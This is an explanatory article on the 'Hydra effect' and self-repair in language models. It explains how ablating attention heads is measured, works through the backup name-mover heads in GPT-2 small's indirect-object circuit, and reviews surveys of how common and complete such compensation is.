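# The Hydra effect: why suppressing one attention head leads later heads to compensate

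## What does an attention head do, and how is its effect measured?

A large language model contains many attention heads, small units that copy information from earlier in a text to the point the model has reached. If a researcher switches off a head that was helping the model towards the right answer, heads in later layers often change their output, and much of the model's behaviour survives. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind named this pattern after the monster of Greek myth that grew new heads when old ones were cut off. They acknowledged that the name fits loosely, because sometimes only one later head compensates, and on average the compensation is incomplete.

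The Hydra effect is a form of self-repair, in which any later part of the model can compensate for a missing part. Both belong to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal parts produce its behavior. To measure self-repair, we need to know how a model produces its next word and what "switching off" a head involves.

### Tokens and the residual stream

Language models work on tokens, which may be whole words or pieces of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan et al., *PatchLens*, 2026). The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has a set of attention heads, which carry information from one token position to another, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a block of neurons that processes each position separately. GPT-2 small, a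 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still use for experiments, has 12 layers with 12 heads in each.

Models of this family, called transformers, are convenient to take apart because a layer does not replace the vector it receives. It adds to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, called the running total at each position the residual stream and described it as a communication channel, which does no processing itself and which every layer reads from and writes to. After the last layer, the total at a given position is simply:

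final residual stream = token embedding + all head outputs + all MLP outputs

The residual stream starts as the token embedding. The heads within a layer run in parallel, and each adds its own output to the stream, so the final sum has a separate term for every head in the model.

A head's output stays in the sum unless a later component writes its negative, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and neurons do this. Because later layers read only from the sum, changing one head's output changes the input to every later layer. The change is direct at that position and reaches later positions through the heads that read from it.

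### Where a head looks and what it copies

A head has two parts, with separate weights. The query-key part determines where the head looks. It computes a "query" vector from the current position and a "key" vector from each position the head can see (the current one and those before it), and the better a key matches the query, the more attention that position gets. The output-value part determines what the head copies from the positions it attends to, and what form the copy takes when it arrives. For the current position i, the output is:

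output at i = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ · (W · xⱼ)

Here xⱼ is the residual stream at position j as the head receives it, Aᵢⱼ is the share of attention that position i gives to position j, and W is a fixed matrix specific to the head. For each i, the attention shares add up to 1. Elhage and colleagues stress that one can study the two parts independently. For instance, one can record the attention shares on one run, hold them fixed, and then look only at what the head copies.

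*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. In a piece of verse, one head attends from the last part of "gleam" back to the line break after "dream". The query-key part matches an "ea" sound at the end of a line with a line break that follows an "ee" sound. The output-value part only copies the line break, which raises the chance that the model ends the line there too.

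Few heads are this simple. Another head in the same model helps to compute the width of a line of text, but it also links the fragments of long words and the two parts of a year (it attends from "776" to "1" in 1776). A measurement of what a head contributes on one kind of text may therefore not hold for another. Heads also use information written by earlier heads. Luger and colleagues found a head attending from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an "a" elsewhere in the text. An earlier head had copied information about Zambia to that "a" from the name of a Zambian nonprofit, and the later head was responding to the copied information. Removing the earlier head would change what the later head has to match.

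### Logits and the direct effect

The model predicts the next token from the final residual stream at the last position. It rescales this vector (the final normalisation) and multiplies it by a matrix that holds one vector for every token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a raw score, called its logit. A standard formula converts the logits into probabilities.

Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only differences between logits matter. McGrath and colleagues therefore subtract the average logit first. Another common measure is the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used it in *Interpretability in the Wild* to score how GPT-2 small completes texts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", subtracting the logit of "John"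 from the logit of "Mary". A difference of 1 means the model gives the right name about 2.7 times the probability of the wrong one.

Because the final residual stream is a sum, the logit of the answer very nearly splits into a sum as well. The obstacle is the normalisation, which divides the whole stream by a scale σ that depends on everything in it. If the researcher holds σ at the value it took in the ordinary run, the obstacle goes away, and up to a constant:

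logit of the answer = Σ (w · c) / σ

The sum runs over the outputs c of all components, and w is the answer's vector in the final matrix, with the normalisation's fixed weights folded in. Each term is one component's direct effect, the amount it adds to the answer's logit by itself. A head raises the answer's logit if its output points the same way as w and lowers it if the output points the other way. This method is called direct logit attribution and is still in everyday use. For example, *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, a 2026 paper, applies it with the same fixed scale.

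Fixing σ is a common but rough approximation. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, calculated the direct effect of every head in GPT-2 small with the scale fixed, then again by subtracting the head's output from the final stream and recomputing the normalisation. The two results differed on average by about 49% of the effect's typical size, with a confidence interval from 30% to 66%. The gap disappeared in a version of the model they had fine-tuned to work without normalisation. The direct effect of a single head is therefore better treated as an estimate than as an exact measurement, at least in models with normalisation.

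A small direct effect does not prove that a head is unimportant. The model computes its prediction from the residual stream at the last position only, so a head's output at any earlier position has no direct effect and can matter only through later heads that read it. At the last position, later heads may amplify or cancel what a head writes, and a later MLP may turn output that did not favour the answer into something that does. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) lists these among the things that the direct path misses, and ranks the changes made by later MLPs as the most serious for heads in early layers.

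### The total effect and freezing

The other way to find out what a head does is to change it and see what happens to the answer. The total effect is the change in the answer's logit when the researcher alters a component and lets everything after it respond. McGrath and colleagues write it in the notation of causal inference, where "do" marks an intervention:

total effect = Y(u | do(Z = z′)) − Y(u)

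Y is the answer's logit, u is the prompt, Z is the component and z′ is the value that the researcher puts in place of its normal output. The matching formula for the direct path adds one condition:

change in direct effect = Y(u | do(Z = z′, M = m(u))) − Y(u)

M stands for all the other components, and m(u) for their values on the same prompt before the intervention. McGrath and colleagues use "direct effect" for the effect of changing the head while the other components are held at those values. It is easier to keep that name for the head's contribution in the intact model and write ΔDE for the change in that contribution. If the head's output is set to zero, ΔDE is the contribution with its sign reversed.

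Freezing a later component means holding it at the value it had before an earlier head was altered. A researcher who alters a head and freezes everything after it sees only that head's own effect on the logit. If the researcher then unfreezes the later components, any further change in the logit comes from their response.

In path patching, a technique from Wang and colleagues, the researcher freezes all the other heads but lets the MLPs recompute. The resulting "direct" effect of a head therefore includes any effect its output has through the MLPs. The fixed-scale formula leaves this out, so figures from the two methods are not strictly comparable.

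### Ways of removing or changing a head

To remove a head from the sum, a researcher has to replace its output with something else, even if only zeros. Replacing a component's output in this way is called ablation, and there are several kinds, which can give different results.

Zero ablation sets the head's output to zero. It is the simplest choice, but zero has no special meaning in the model. Later layers may depend on the head's average output as a constant input, and removing it would then do damage that has little to do with the information the head was carrying. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) still uses it for the main experiments, but describes zero as arbitrary and repeats the experiments with mean ablation as a check.

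Mean ablation replaces the head's output with its average over a set of texts. This keeps whatever is constant across the set and removes what varies, so the choice of texts matters. Wang and colleagues wanted to erase the information about which name was the right answer while keeping the grammar. They averaged over sentences built from the same templates but with three unrelated names, so that no name stood out as the answer.

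Resample ablation replaces the head's output with the output it produced on a different text, so the replacement is at least a value that the head really takes somewhere. The measurement is noisy, because one replacement text may happen to push the answer up and another down. McGrath and colleagues used 15 alternative prompts for each measurement. On average, the direct effect of the ablated layer fell to about zero, but the results of individual replacements varied widely.

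Resample ablation is a form of activation patching, a more general technique in which the researcher runs the model on one input while setting a component to its value on another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives a simple example. The researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the internal values. They then run it on "The Colosseum is in", overwrite one component with its saved value, and measure how far the logits move from "Rome" towards "Paris". They repeat this for each component of interest. In a similar demonstration by Lincroft and colleagues, copying the state of a single layer at the word "Tower" from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower was enough to make the model place the Colosseum in Paris.

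Patching lets the researcher choose what to vary. Patching from the sentence about the Louvre shows where the model processes the landmark, while patching from an Italian sentence about the Colosseum would show where it tracks the language. The direction of patching also affects what is tested. Copying values from an altered prompt into the normal run, which amounts to resample ablation, tests whether the behaviour depends on a component. Copying values from the normal run into the altered one tests whether the component is enough to restore the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the two tests are not symmetric and can identify different components.

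In steering, unlike ablation, the researcher keeps the head in place and shifts its output or its attention by a chosen amount in a chosen direction. Steering can be applied at many strengths, whereas an ablation gives only one before-and-after comparison. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) treats each kind of ablation as a single uncontrolled point on such a scale of strengths.

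### Self-repair as a number

Suppose that a head contributes 0.5 to the logit of the right answer. Removing the head should lower that logit by at least 0.5, because its own contribution is gone and later components that use its output may also go wrong, which should lower the logit further. McGrath and colleagues therefore initially expected the total effect of an ablation to be at least as large as the direct effect it removes.

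Often it is smaller. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the gap between the two:

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

Δlogit, the total effect, is the change in the answer's logit when all later components can change in response to the ablation. ΔDE is the change in the ablated head's own direct effect. Resample ablation replaces the head's output with its output on an unrelated text, which seldom raises the same answer's logit. The head's new direct effect is therefore close to zero, and ΔDE is close to the negative of its original direct effect.

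For the head that contributes 0.5, ΔDE is about −0.5. Suppose ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2. Self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, which means that changes elsewhere in the model made up for 0.3 of the 0.5 lost.

If the logit had instead fallen by the full 0.5, self-repair would be zero. If it had risen by 0.1, self-repair would be 0.6, which is more than the head had contributed, and the model would be doing better without the head. Rushing and Nanda found such cases on individual tokens. If the logit had fallen by 0.8, self-repair would be −0.3. The later components would have lowered the logit further, presumably because they depended on what the head wrote. Rushing and Nanda call this downstream breakage and do not count it as repair.

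A negative value signals breakage only if the ablated head had been helping the answer. Suppose instead that the head was working against the answer, with a direct effect of −0.4. Removing it should raise the logit by 0.4. If the logit rises by only 0.1, the formula gives 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3, which means compensation, because the later components have pulled the logit back towards its original value.

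Since every part of the logit is some component's direct effect, the total can also be split according to where the compensation happened:

self-repair = change in the direct effects of later heads + change in the direct effects of later MLPs + change due to the final normalisation

The Hydra effect is the part due to later attention heads or layers contributing more. The last term is needed because the ablation also changes the scale σ, which is held fixed when calculating the direct effects. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) similarly measures repair as the gap between the model's actual output and a baseline in which the later parts do not respond.

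A compensation figure of 0.3 can arise in different ways. A later head may go from contributing nothing to raising the answer's score by 0.3, or it may stop lowering the score by 0.3. Only the first looks like the head taking over for the suppressed one, since in the second it seems to have just stopped opposing the answer. The measure also starts from direct effects, so it captures little of the effect that heads have through other heads.

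This matters because ablation is a standard way of testing what each head does. Researchers use it to find circuits, the subsets of components said to carry out a given behaviour, and, as Ahmad and colleagues point out, to check whether a model has really unlearned something. Both uses assume that a component matters if the behaviour suffers without it. Yet when Wang and colleagues removed the three heads that did most to copy the right name into GPT-2 small's answer, the logit difference fell by only 5%. From that result alone, one would conclude that the heads hardly mattered. Rushing and Nanda add that if a head has a large direct effect but the model compensates completely for its loss, it is unclear whether to call the head important or irrelevant.

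## What happened when the name-copying heads of GPT-2 small were removed?

In 2022, Wang and colleagues were studying how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They had found three heads that copy the right name into the answer, and they removed all three to check for any they had missed. To their surprise, the model performed almost as well as before, because other heads now supplied the name. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) describe this in *Copy Suppression* as the first known example of self-repair, and Rushing and Nanda trace the discovery to the same task.

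### How GPT-2 small picks the right name

In the task Wang and colleagues call indirect object identification, the first clause of a sentence introduces two people, the second repeats one of them as the giver, and the right continuation is the other person's name. They generated test sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small's logit for the right name was on average 3.56 higher than its logit for the repeated one, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1. The right name scored higher 99.3% of the time.

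The circuit has 26 heads. Researchers name each head by its layer and its number within that layer, both counted from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9, and the last layer of GPT-2 small is layer 11. The circuit detects which name occurs twice, rules it out, and outputs the remaining name.

The model detects the repetition at the second "John". Some heads there attend directly to the first "John". Others attend to the word after it, "went", which earlier heads have marked as following "John". These heads mostly pass on the position of the first "John" rather than the name itself. When Wang and colleagues patched in outputs from sentences with a different repeated name in the same position, the logit difference hardly changed.

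Four heads in layers 7 and 8 then rule out "John". At the last word, "to", they pick up the information from the second "John" and write it where the name-copying heads use it in their queries, which turns those heads' attention away from "John". Wang and colleagues tested this by replacing the four heads' output with their output on sentences in which the two people had swapped roles. The logit difference went from 3.55 to −3.16, so the wrong name now scored higher, by almost as much as the right name had before.

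Three heads, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, do the copying, and Wang and colleagues call them name movers. From the last position they give the right name 0.59 of their attention on average, and they copy whatever name they attend to. To test the copying separately from the attention, Wang and colleagues passed the model's internal vector for a name through each head's output-value matrix, as if the head were attending only to that name. For these heads, the same name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

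Two more heads, 10.7 and 11.10, attend to names in the same way as the name movers but lower the score of the name they attend to, so in the intact model they make the right answer less likely. Wang and colleagues call them negative name movers.

### The knockout

Wang and colleagues had searched for the heads that write the answer by path patching one head at a time, using replacement outputs from sentences with three unrelated names. Replacing the output of head 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 sharply lowered the logit difference, while replacing that of 10.7 or 11.10 raised it. Replacing the outputs of most other heads had little effect.

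They then knocked out the three name movers together, using mean ablation, and the logit difference fell by 5%, or a little under 0.2. With those heads still out, they measured each remaining head's effect again. Heads that had previously helped only slightly were now the main contributors. The negative name movers reduced the logit difference less than before, and one of them, head 10.7, now increased it.

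The change in head 10.7 is odd, even given later findings about it. According to McDougall and colleagues, the head mainly does copy suppression, which means it lowers the score of a token that earlier parts of the model are about to copy. With the name movers gone, there is less copying to suppress, so the head's effect should shrink towards zero. Instead it went past zero, which means the head now raises the score of the right name relative to the repeated one. Since the measure is the difference between the two scores, the head could do this just by lowering "John" more than "Mary".

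To list the backup heads, Wang and colleagues took the heads that raised the logit difference after the knockout, excluded any that already had a role in the circuit, and kept the eight whose effect was above 2%. They call this choice arbitrary and say the exact selection makes little difference to how the circuit performs.

### The eight backup heads

Wang and colleagues also examined what these eight heads do in the intact model and found that their roles differ. A head can respond only to heads in earlier layers, so the last column of the table follows from the order of the layers.

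| Head | Attends mainly to | What it writes | Name movers it can respond to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.0 | the right name | raises that name | none |
| 10.1, 10.6, 10.10 | the right name | raises that name | 9.6 and 9.9 |
| 10.2 | both names equally | raises both | 9.6 and 9.9 |
| 11.9 | both names equally | raises both | all three |
| 11.2 | the repeated name, first occurrence | raises mainly the repeated name | all three |
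| 9.7 | the repeated name, second occurrence | lowers that name | none |

Heads 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10 are the clearest evidence that one head can take over another's attention role. They attend to the same positions as the name movers and copy the same names, and they come after two of the three heads they replace. However, they were already attending to the right name before the knockout, so the knockout increased their existing contribution rather than giving them a new role. McDougall and colleagues later found, from the model's weights, that backup heads attend less to a name when the name movers are copying it, which would explain why the backup heads contribute so little in the intact model.

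The other heads fit the label less well. Head 11.2 mostly promotes the wrong name in the intact model, which should lower the logit difference, yet it was listed because it raised the difference. Either its behaviour changes substantially after the knockout, or its effect runs through the final MLP, which the measurement allowed to respond. Wang and colleagues are not entirely consistent about 9.7. The appendix to their paper describes it as writing negatively, as in the table, whereas the main text describes a head that copies the second "John". They acknowledge that they did not investigate this variety thoroughly.

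Heads 9.0 and 9.7 cannot have compensated for the knockout, because it could not change their outputs. Of the removed heads, 9.6 and 9.9 are in the same layer as 9.0 and 9.7, and 10.0 is in a later layer.

They could get onto the list because the 2% cutoff applied to a head's effect after the knockout, not to its growth. A head that had made the same small contribution all along would pass. Its measured effect could even rise somewhat while its output stayed the same, because the knockout changes the final normalisation and the input to the later MLPs.

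When Ahmad and colleagues varied the outputs of heads 9.6 and 9.9 in this circuit, they likewise treated only heads above layer 9 as able to respond. Some heads in layer 9 or below still showed small shifts in their measured effect, typically about a tenth as large as those of the later heads. Such shifts would be expected if the parts of the model that read these heads' output had changed.

The published list contains the heads that still push towards the right answer after the name movers are removed, and only six of the eight can have changed their behaviour. McDougall and colleagues define a backup head more strictly, as one that responds to an ablation by imitating the ablated head. Head 9.0 does not meet this definition, even though its attention pattern resembles a name mover's as closely as any.

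### Measuring the change

Wang and colleagues showed that backup heads existed, but said less about how much of the loss each group of heads compensated for. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studied that question in the same circuit while testing a method for finding backups. This is the only circuit with a documented list of backup heads to check such a method against.

They removed the three name movers and calculated the direct contribution of every head to the logit difference, before and after:

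| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | +2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| Eight listed backups | +0.57 | +1.68 | +1.11 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 | +1.16 |
| Logit difference of the whole model | 2.57 | 2.29 | −0.28 |

(The first three rows do not add up to the last, because MLPs and the token embedding contribute too.)

The name movers had supplied almost all of the model's preference for the right name. When they were removed, the listed backups roughly tripled their contribution, and the preference fell by only 0.28. But the backups account for slightly less than half of what the heads recovered. The rest came from heads that are not on the list, which as a group went from lowering the preference for the right name to raising it. That group includes 10.7 and 11.10, to which McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the self-repair on this task. A large part of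 the recovery therefore came from the weakening of this negative effect, so calling all of it "backup" would be misleading.

Head 10.6, one of the backups, puts 0.29 of its attention on the right name in the intact model but adds only 0.07 to the logit difference. After the knockout it adds 0.21. No single backup of that size could replace a name mover, so the compensation depends on many small increases. The backups' outputs grew by only about 15% in overall size, which suggests that the knockout mostly changed what they write.

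The increase was also gradual. Gong and colleagues removed the name movers one at a time, starting with the one with the largest individual effect, and each time measured how much also removing a backup head hurt performance. The average harm rose from 0.046 with all the name movers in place to 0.059, 0.083 and finally 0.102. For randomly chosen heads, it stayed close to 0.01 after the first name mover was removed.

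The backups' contributions could rise without being what keeps the answer intact, so Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and froze the eight backups at their original outputs. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57, from 2.29 to about 1.7. The backups' original contribution was also 0.57, but this is a coincidence. Freezing eight random heads instead lowered the logit difference by 0.27 on average, but with a spread of 0.37 between runs, so the comparison with random heads is weaker than it looks from the averages.

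Freezing 9.0 and 9.7 at the outputs they would have had anyway changes nothing, so the 0.57 loss from freezing must come from the six backups in layers 10 and 11. That loss is only about half of the 1.11 that the backups had gained. Presumably other heads partly compensated while the backups were frozen, in which case 0.57 understates the backups' contribution.

### Why the drop was 11% and not 5%

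The fall from 2.57 to 2.29 is 11%, about twice what Wang and colleagues reported for removing the same three heads from the same model. The experiments differ in at least two ways that could explain the larger drop.

Wang and colleagues used mean ablation, which keeps whatever a name mover head writes in every sentence of this kind, such as the information that a name should come next. Gong and colleagues used zero ablation, which removes that too. Ahmad and colleagues show that the two methods also remove different amounts of the information about which name is right. For a typical pair of sentences, mean ablation of heads 9.6 and 9.9 sets each head's output to the point where it favours neither name, while zero ablation does so only if that point is zero.

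The two studies also used different sentences. Wang and colleagues averaged over 15 templates, with the two names in either order. Gong and colleagues mainly used one template, in which the right name always comes first. The logit difference before ablation was smaller there (2.57 against 3.56), so the same loss is a larger percentage of it. In absolute terms, the losses are about 0.18 for Wang and colleagues (5%) and 0.28 for Gong and colleagues (11%), which are proportionally closer than the percentages are. It is unclear how much of the remaining gap comes from the ablation and how much from the sentences, but most of the logit difference remained in both studies.

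### Removing the backups too

If the backups protect the answer, removing them along with the name movers should do far more harm than removing either group alone. Gong and colleagues found that it does. Removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference by 0.28, and removing the eight backups lowered it by 0.30, but removing all eleven heads lowered it by 1.30. That is 1.9 times the sum of the losses from removing each head separately, which was 0.67. For random sets of heads of the same size, the joint loss roughly matched the sum.

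Removing the eight backups causes a loss of 0.30 when the name movers are present and about 1.0 when they are not. The latter loss is larger than the 0.57 lost by freezing the backups, because removal takes away their ordinary contribution as well as the increase.

With all eleven heads removed, about half of the original logit difference remained, and the model still gave the right answer on 71% of the sentences. Parts of GPT-2 small other than the name movers and the listed backups can therefore also favour the right name.

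Heads 9.0 and 9.7 might still count as backups in a looser sense, because a head can matter more after a knockout without changing its output. If two heads write the same information and the rest of the model needs only one copy, removing both has a large effect even though removing either one alone has little. The figure of 1.30 for the joint removal covers all eleven heads together, so it doesn't show whether 9.0 and 9.7 are redundant in this way or make the same small contribution whether or not the name movers are present.

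## How common and how complete is self-repair?

The name-copying heads of GPT-2 small show self-repair in only one small model, on one kind of sentence. Two studies have looked for it more widely. McGrath and colleagues removed whole layers from a much larger model while it recalled facts, and Rushing and Nanda removed single heads from several models on ordinary text. Both studies found a good deal of self-repair, but they measured it too differently for their results to be combined into one number.

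### Removing whole layers during factual recall

McGrath and colleagues studied a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 prompts from Counterfact, a collection of factual statements. Each prompt stops just before the fact, as in "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", where the answer is baseball. On every prompt, they ablated each attention layer (all of its heads at once) and each MLP layer, one layer at a time. They ablated only at the last token position, averaged over 15 replacement prompts, and measured the logit of the token the intact model had ranked first.

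"The Hydra Effect: Emergent Self-repair in Language Model Computations" compared each layer's direct effect with the damage done by ablating it. The two measures were poorly correlated except in the late layers. In most layers, and on most prompts, the direct effect was larger, so something after the ablated layer had to be making up the difference.

They calculated the direct effect of every later layer with and without the ablation and added up the changes. The total, which they call the compensatory effect, includes the response of the ablated layer's own MLP, which comes after the attention heads. Rushing and Nanda's self-repair is the same sum plus a term for the final normalisation.

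Suppose an attention layer adds 1.0 to the answer's logit. When that layer is removed, a later attention layer adds 0.4 more than before, and a later MLP that had been lowering the logit lowers it by 0.3 less. The compensatory effect is 0.7, so the logit falls by only 0.3.

For each ablated layer, McGrath and colleagues then plotted the compensatory effect against the layer's direct effect, with one point per prompt, and fitted a straight line. The slope shows how much the later layers restore per unit the ablated layer contributed, while the share of variance explained shows how closely the points follow the line. These two measures can be very different. For example, if the later layers restored exactly a tenth of the loss on every prompt, the line would explain 100% of the variance, but its slope would be only 0.1.

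The slope was below 1 for every layer past layer 13, so the compensation was incomplete. It was strongest in the middle layers, where the later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit.

The study's other prominent number, 92%, is the share of variance explained when layer 23 was ablated, the highest share for any layer. The direct effect of layer 23 therefore predicted the later layers' response very well, but those layers did not necessarily restore 92% of the loss.

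The layer 23 result also provides very little evidence of heads replacing heads. Almost all of the response came from MLPs, which had been pushing the answer's logit down and pushed less after the ablation. Attention layers accounted for more of the response when an earlier layer was ablated, but by layer 22 the MLPs' response was already much more predictable than the attention layers' response. The 70% figure also combines attention layers and MLPs, so only part of it comes from the Hydra effect proper, in which later attention layers contribute more.

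In some cases, a later attention layer compensated for an ablated one. When McGrath and colleagues ablated the attention heads of layer 18, those of layer 20 substantially increased their direct effect on the answer. The other attention layers hardly changed, while several MLPs suppressed the answer less. This is the study's clearest example of the Hydra effect, but it comes from individual prompts, and the researchers call that evidence largely anecdotal. Because they worked with whole layers, they could not tell whether one head in layer 20 compensated or several did. They also left open whether the same heads compensate in different contexts and how often the effect occurs outside factual recall.

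### Removing single heads on ordinary text

Removing a whole layer removes many heads at once, which is a drastic change. Rushing and Nanda thought smaller ablations might give cleaner results, so they removed one head at a time. They tested models as large as Llama-7B, including GPT-2 small, GPT-2 medium and models from the openly released Pythia family, the smallest of which was Pythia-160M. They ran most of the models on a million tokens, and the rest on fewer, from The Pile, the large and varied collection of text used to train the Pythia models. They measured the logit of the token that actually came next in the text, whether or not the model had ranked it first.

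Their main plot has one point for each head, with the head's average direct effect on the horizontal axis and the average change in the logit when they ablate the head on the vertical axis. If nothing compensates, the logit falls by the head's direct effect, and the point lies on the line y = −x. If the model compensates completely, the logit does not change, and the point lies on the horizontal axis. Partial self-repair puts the point between the two lines.

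For a head that normally helps, a point above the horizontal axis means the model did better without it. A point below the diagonal indicates downstream breakage, where removing the head hurts the model by more than the head's direct effect.

In Pythia-1B, many heads fell between the two lines, surprisingly including heads in the last layer. In the Pythia models, a layer's heads and MLP work in parallel on the same input, so no head or MLP comes after the last layer's heads, and only the final normalisation can respond when one is suppressed. Some of what the survey counts as self-repair is therefore a change of scale, not another component taking over the head's work.

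Most heads have a sizeable direct effect on only a few tokens, so an average over all tokens hides much of what a head does. To compare models, Rushing and Nanda kept only the 2% of tokens on which each head's direct effect was highest, about 20,000 tokens per head in a sample of a million. The results describe each head when it is contributing most and may not hold for other tokens. Selecting tokens this way probably also increases the share of self-repair that comes from normalisation. They point out that when one head strongly pushes the output towards the correct token, other components are likely to do so too, which makes the change of scale larger.

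On these tokens, many heads in the later layers of every model tested showed self-repair. The models came from three families, and the largest was more than 40 times the size of the smallest, so self-repair is clearly not peculiar to GPT-2 small or to sentences about Mary and John. It was also incomplete, since removing a head usually still lowered the logit by a small but noticeable amount.

The amount of self-repair varied a great deal, even between heads in the same layer. Rushing and Nanda say their plots immediately rule out the idea that models restore a fixed share of what any late head contributes, such as the roughly 70% one might guess from the Chinchilla result.

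They give no overall percentage of their own, because dividing the compensation by the head's direct effect produces unusable values when that effect is small. If a head contributes 0.01 to the logit and later components shift it by 0.1, the head counts as "1,000% repaired", and a few such cases can dominate an average. Researchers can limit each value to between 0 and 100%, or leave out tokens with small direct effects, but the result then depends heavily on those choices.

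The variation from token to token was larger still. Rushing and Nanda plotted 5,000 individual tokens for each of four hand-picked heads in Pythia-410M. Heads 20.6 and 22.11 seemed self-repaired on average, but on single tokens the compensation was sometimes far smaller than the head's direct effect and sometimes far larger. When it was larger, the model gave the right token a higher logit without the head than with it.

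Heads 20.14 and 23.1 showed no clear relation between the direct effect and the change in the logit. This is unsurprising for a head that contributes little. But head 20.14 often contributes a lot, and the paper suggests that the model may compensate for it almost completely.

Some of this scatter may come from resample ablation, which is noisy unless the researcher averages over many replacement texts. Rushing and Nanda describe using only one, so a single point on their plots may depend partly on which text they used. But this noise probably doesn't explain why heads differ so much in their averages over thousands of tokens.

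The share of damage that is repaired varies from head to head and from token to token, which is arguably a bigger problem for ablation studies than the average amount of repair. If 70% of the damage were repaired for every late head, a researcher could scale up the measured damage to recover the head's contribution. Because the share varies, no fixed correction works, and the researcher has to measure how later components respond on the prompts in question.

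### Where self-repair seems to be absent

In both surveys, the evidence for self-repair comes mainly from the middle and later layers. Early layers of the Chinchilla model had almost no direct effect on the answer, yet ablating them damaged it a lot, so any compensation was clearly not enough.

But neither survey could have measured repair in early layers well. Both compare the loss in the logit with the direct effect of the ablated part, and an early head has hardly any direct effect. Suppose an early head passes on information that a later head needs, and a second early head supplies the same information when the first is ablated. The second head would reduce the damage, but the surveys would have no baseline for measuring the reduction. The absence of self-repair in their early-layer results is therefore partly due to this limit of the measure.

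McGrath and colleagues found little relation between direct effect and compensation in the last layers, which have few layers after them to compensate. Rushing and Nanda still found self-repair there because their measure includes the final normalisation.

Rushing and Nanda also observe informally that previous-token heads and induction heads do not seem to be repaired. Previous-token heads mark each token with the one before it, and induction heads use those marks to continue a repeated sequence. If "Harry Potter" has already appeared and "Harry" appears again, an induction head attends to the earlier "Potter" and raises its score. Rushing and Nanda suggest that models may rely on particular heads for such basic operations in every text, with no other heads that can take over. The lack of a baseline is again a problem for previous-token heads, because they affect the answer mostly through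 other heads.

The name task gives similar results. Removing the three name movers lowered GPT-2 small's logit difference by only 0.28 out of 2.57. When Gong and colleagues instead removed the induction heads that help to detect the repeated name, the difference fell by 1.34, and when they removed the heads that steer attention away from that name, it fell by 1.31. These groups of heads do different jobs, so the comparison is not like for like, but it shows that removing heads that supply information to the name movers can roughly halve the model's preference for the right name.

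The same researchers tested more directly whether later heads carry some of the repair for these other groups. They used four groups of primary heads in GPT-2 small: name movers, induction heads, the heads that steer attention away from the repeated name, and the "duplicate-token" heads that attend from a repeated word to its first occurrence. With three prompt templates for each group, this made 12 test cases. In each one they removed the whole group and then froze the remaining heads, one at a time, at their original outputs:

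repair by a head = performance with the group removed − performance with the group removed and the head frozen

If freezing a head makes performance worse, the head's response to the removal was helping. Performance meant the logit difference between the two names for the name movers and the attention-steering heads, and how well the model continued a repeated sequence of tokens for the other two groups.

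Gong and colleagues did not report how much of the loss the heads restored. They used the repair values to check their method for finding backup heads, which scores each head by how much more it matters once the primary group is gone. On separate prompts, they compared the heads' ranking by this score with their ranking by repair value. A rank agreement of 1 would mean the two rankings were identical, and 0 would mean they were unrelated.

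| Group removed | Mean rank agreement |
|---|---|
| Name movers | +0.204 |
| Induction heads | +0.193 |
| Attention-steering heads | +0.066 |
| Duplicate-token heads | +0.030 |
| Mean of the four groups | +0.123 |

The agreement was positive in 11 of the 12 cases, and the confidence interval for the mean runs from +0.047 to +0.201. The relation is therefore probably real but weak, and it is close to zero for duplicate-token heads.

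The result for induction heads is almost as high as the one for name movers, which fits poorly with the idea that nothing compensates for induction heads. If no head's response made any difference, the repair values would be mostly noise and should not agree with a score calculated on other prompts. However, a ranking doesn't show how much the top heads restore, which could be a large part of the loss or a tiny part. It is quite possible that later heads respond to the loss of induction heads, but too weakly for Rushing and Nanda to have noticed in passing. The two observations also differ in the kind of text and in whether one head or a whole group was removed.

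### Newer and larger models

No one appears to have published a comparable survey of the large models released in 2025 and 2026. In October 2026, Ahmad and colleagues still described Rushing and Nanda's work as the most systematic study of self-repair. The largest model in that study, Llama-7B, dates from early 2023.

Later studies use somewhat newer models but ask narrower questions. Ahmad and colleagues tested versions of Llama 3, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral with 7 to 9 billion parameters, released in 2024, only on judging whether a statement is true or false. They intervened on one or two neurons in each model and studied how a selected set of later components responded. Their results show that compensation also occurs in these models, but not how common it is across their heads.

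Gong and colleagues extended their work on induction heads to eight models other than GPT-2, the largest being Llama-3.1-8B. In each model, removing the four strongest induction heads along with ten others selected by the team's score did more damage than removing the same four with ten random heads. This suggests that the selected heads matter for the behaviour. It does not show how much they compensate when only the four are missing, and some of them may already have been doing the same work before any heads were removed.

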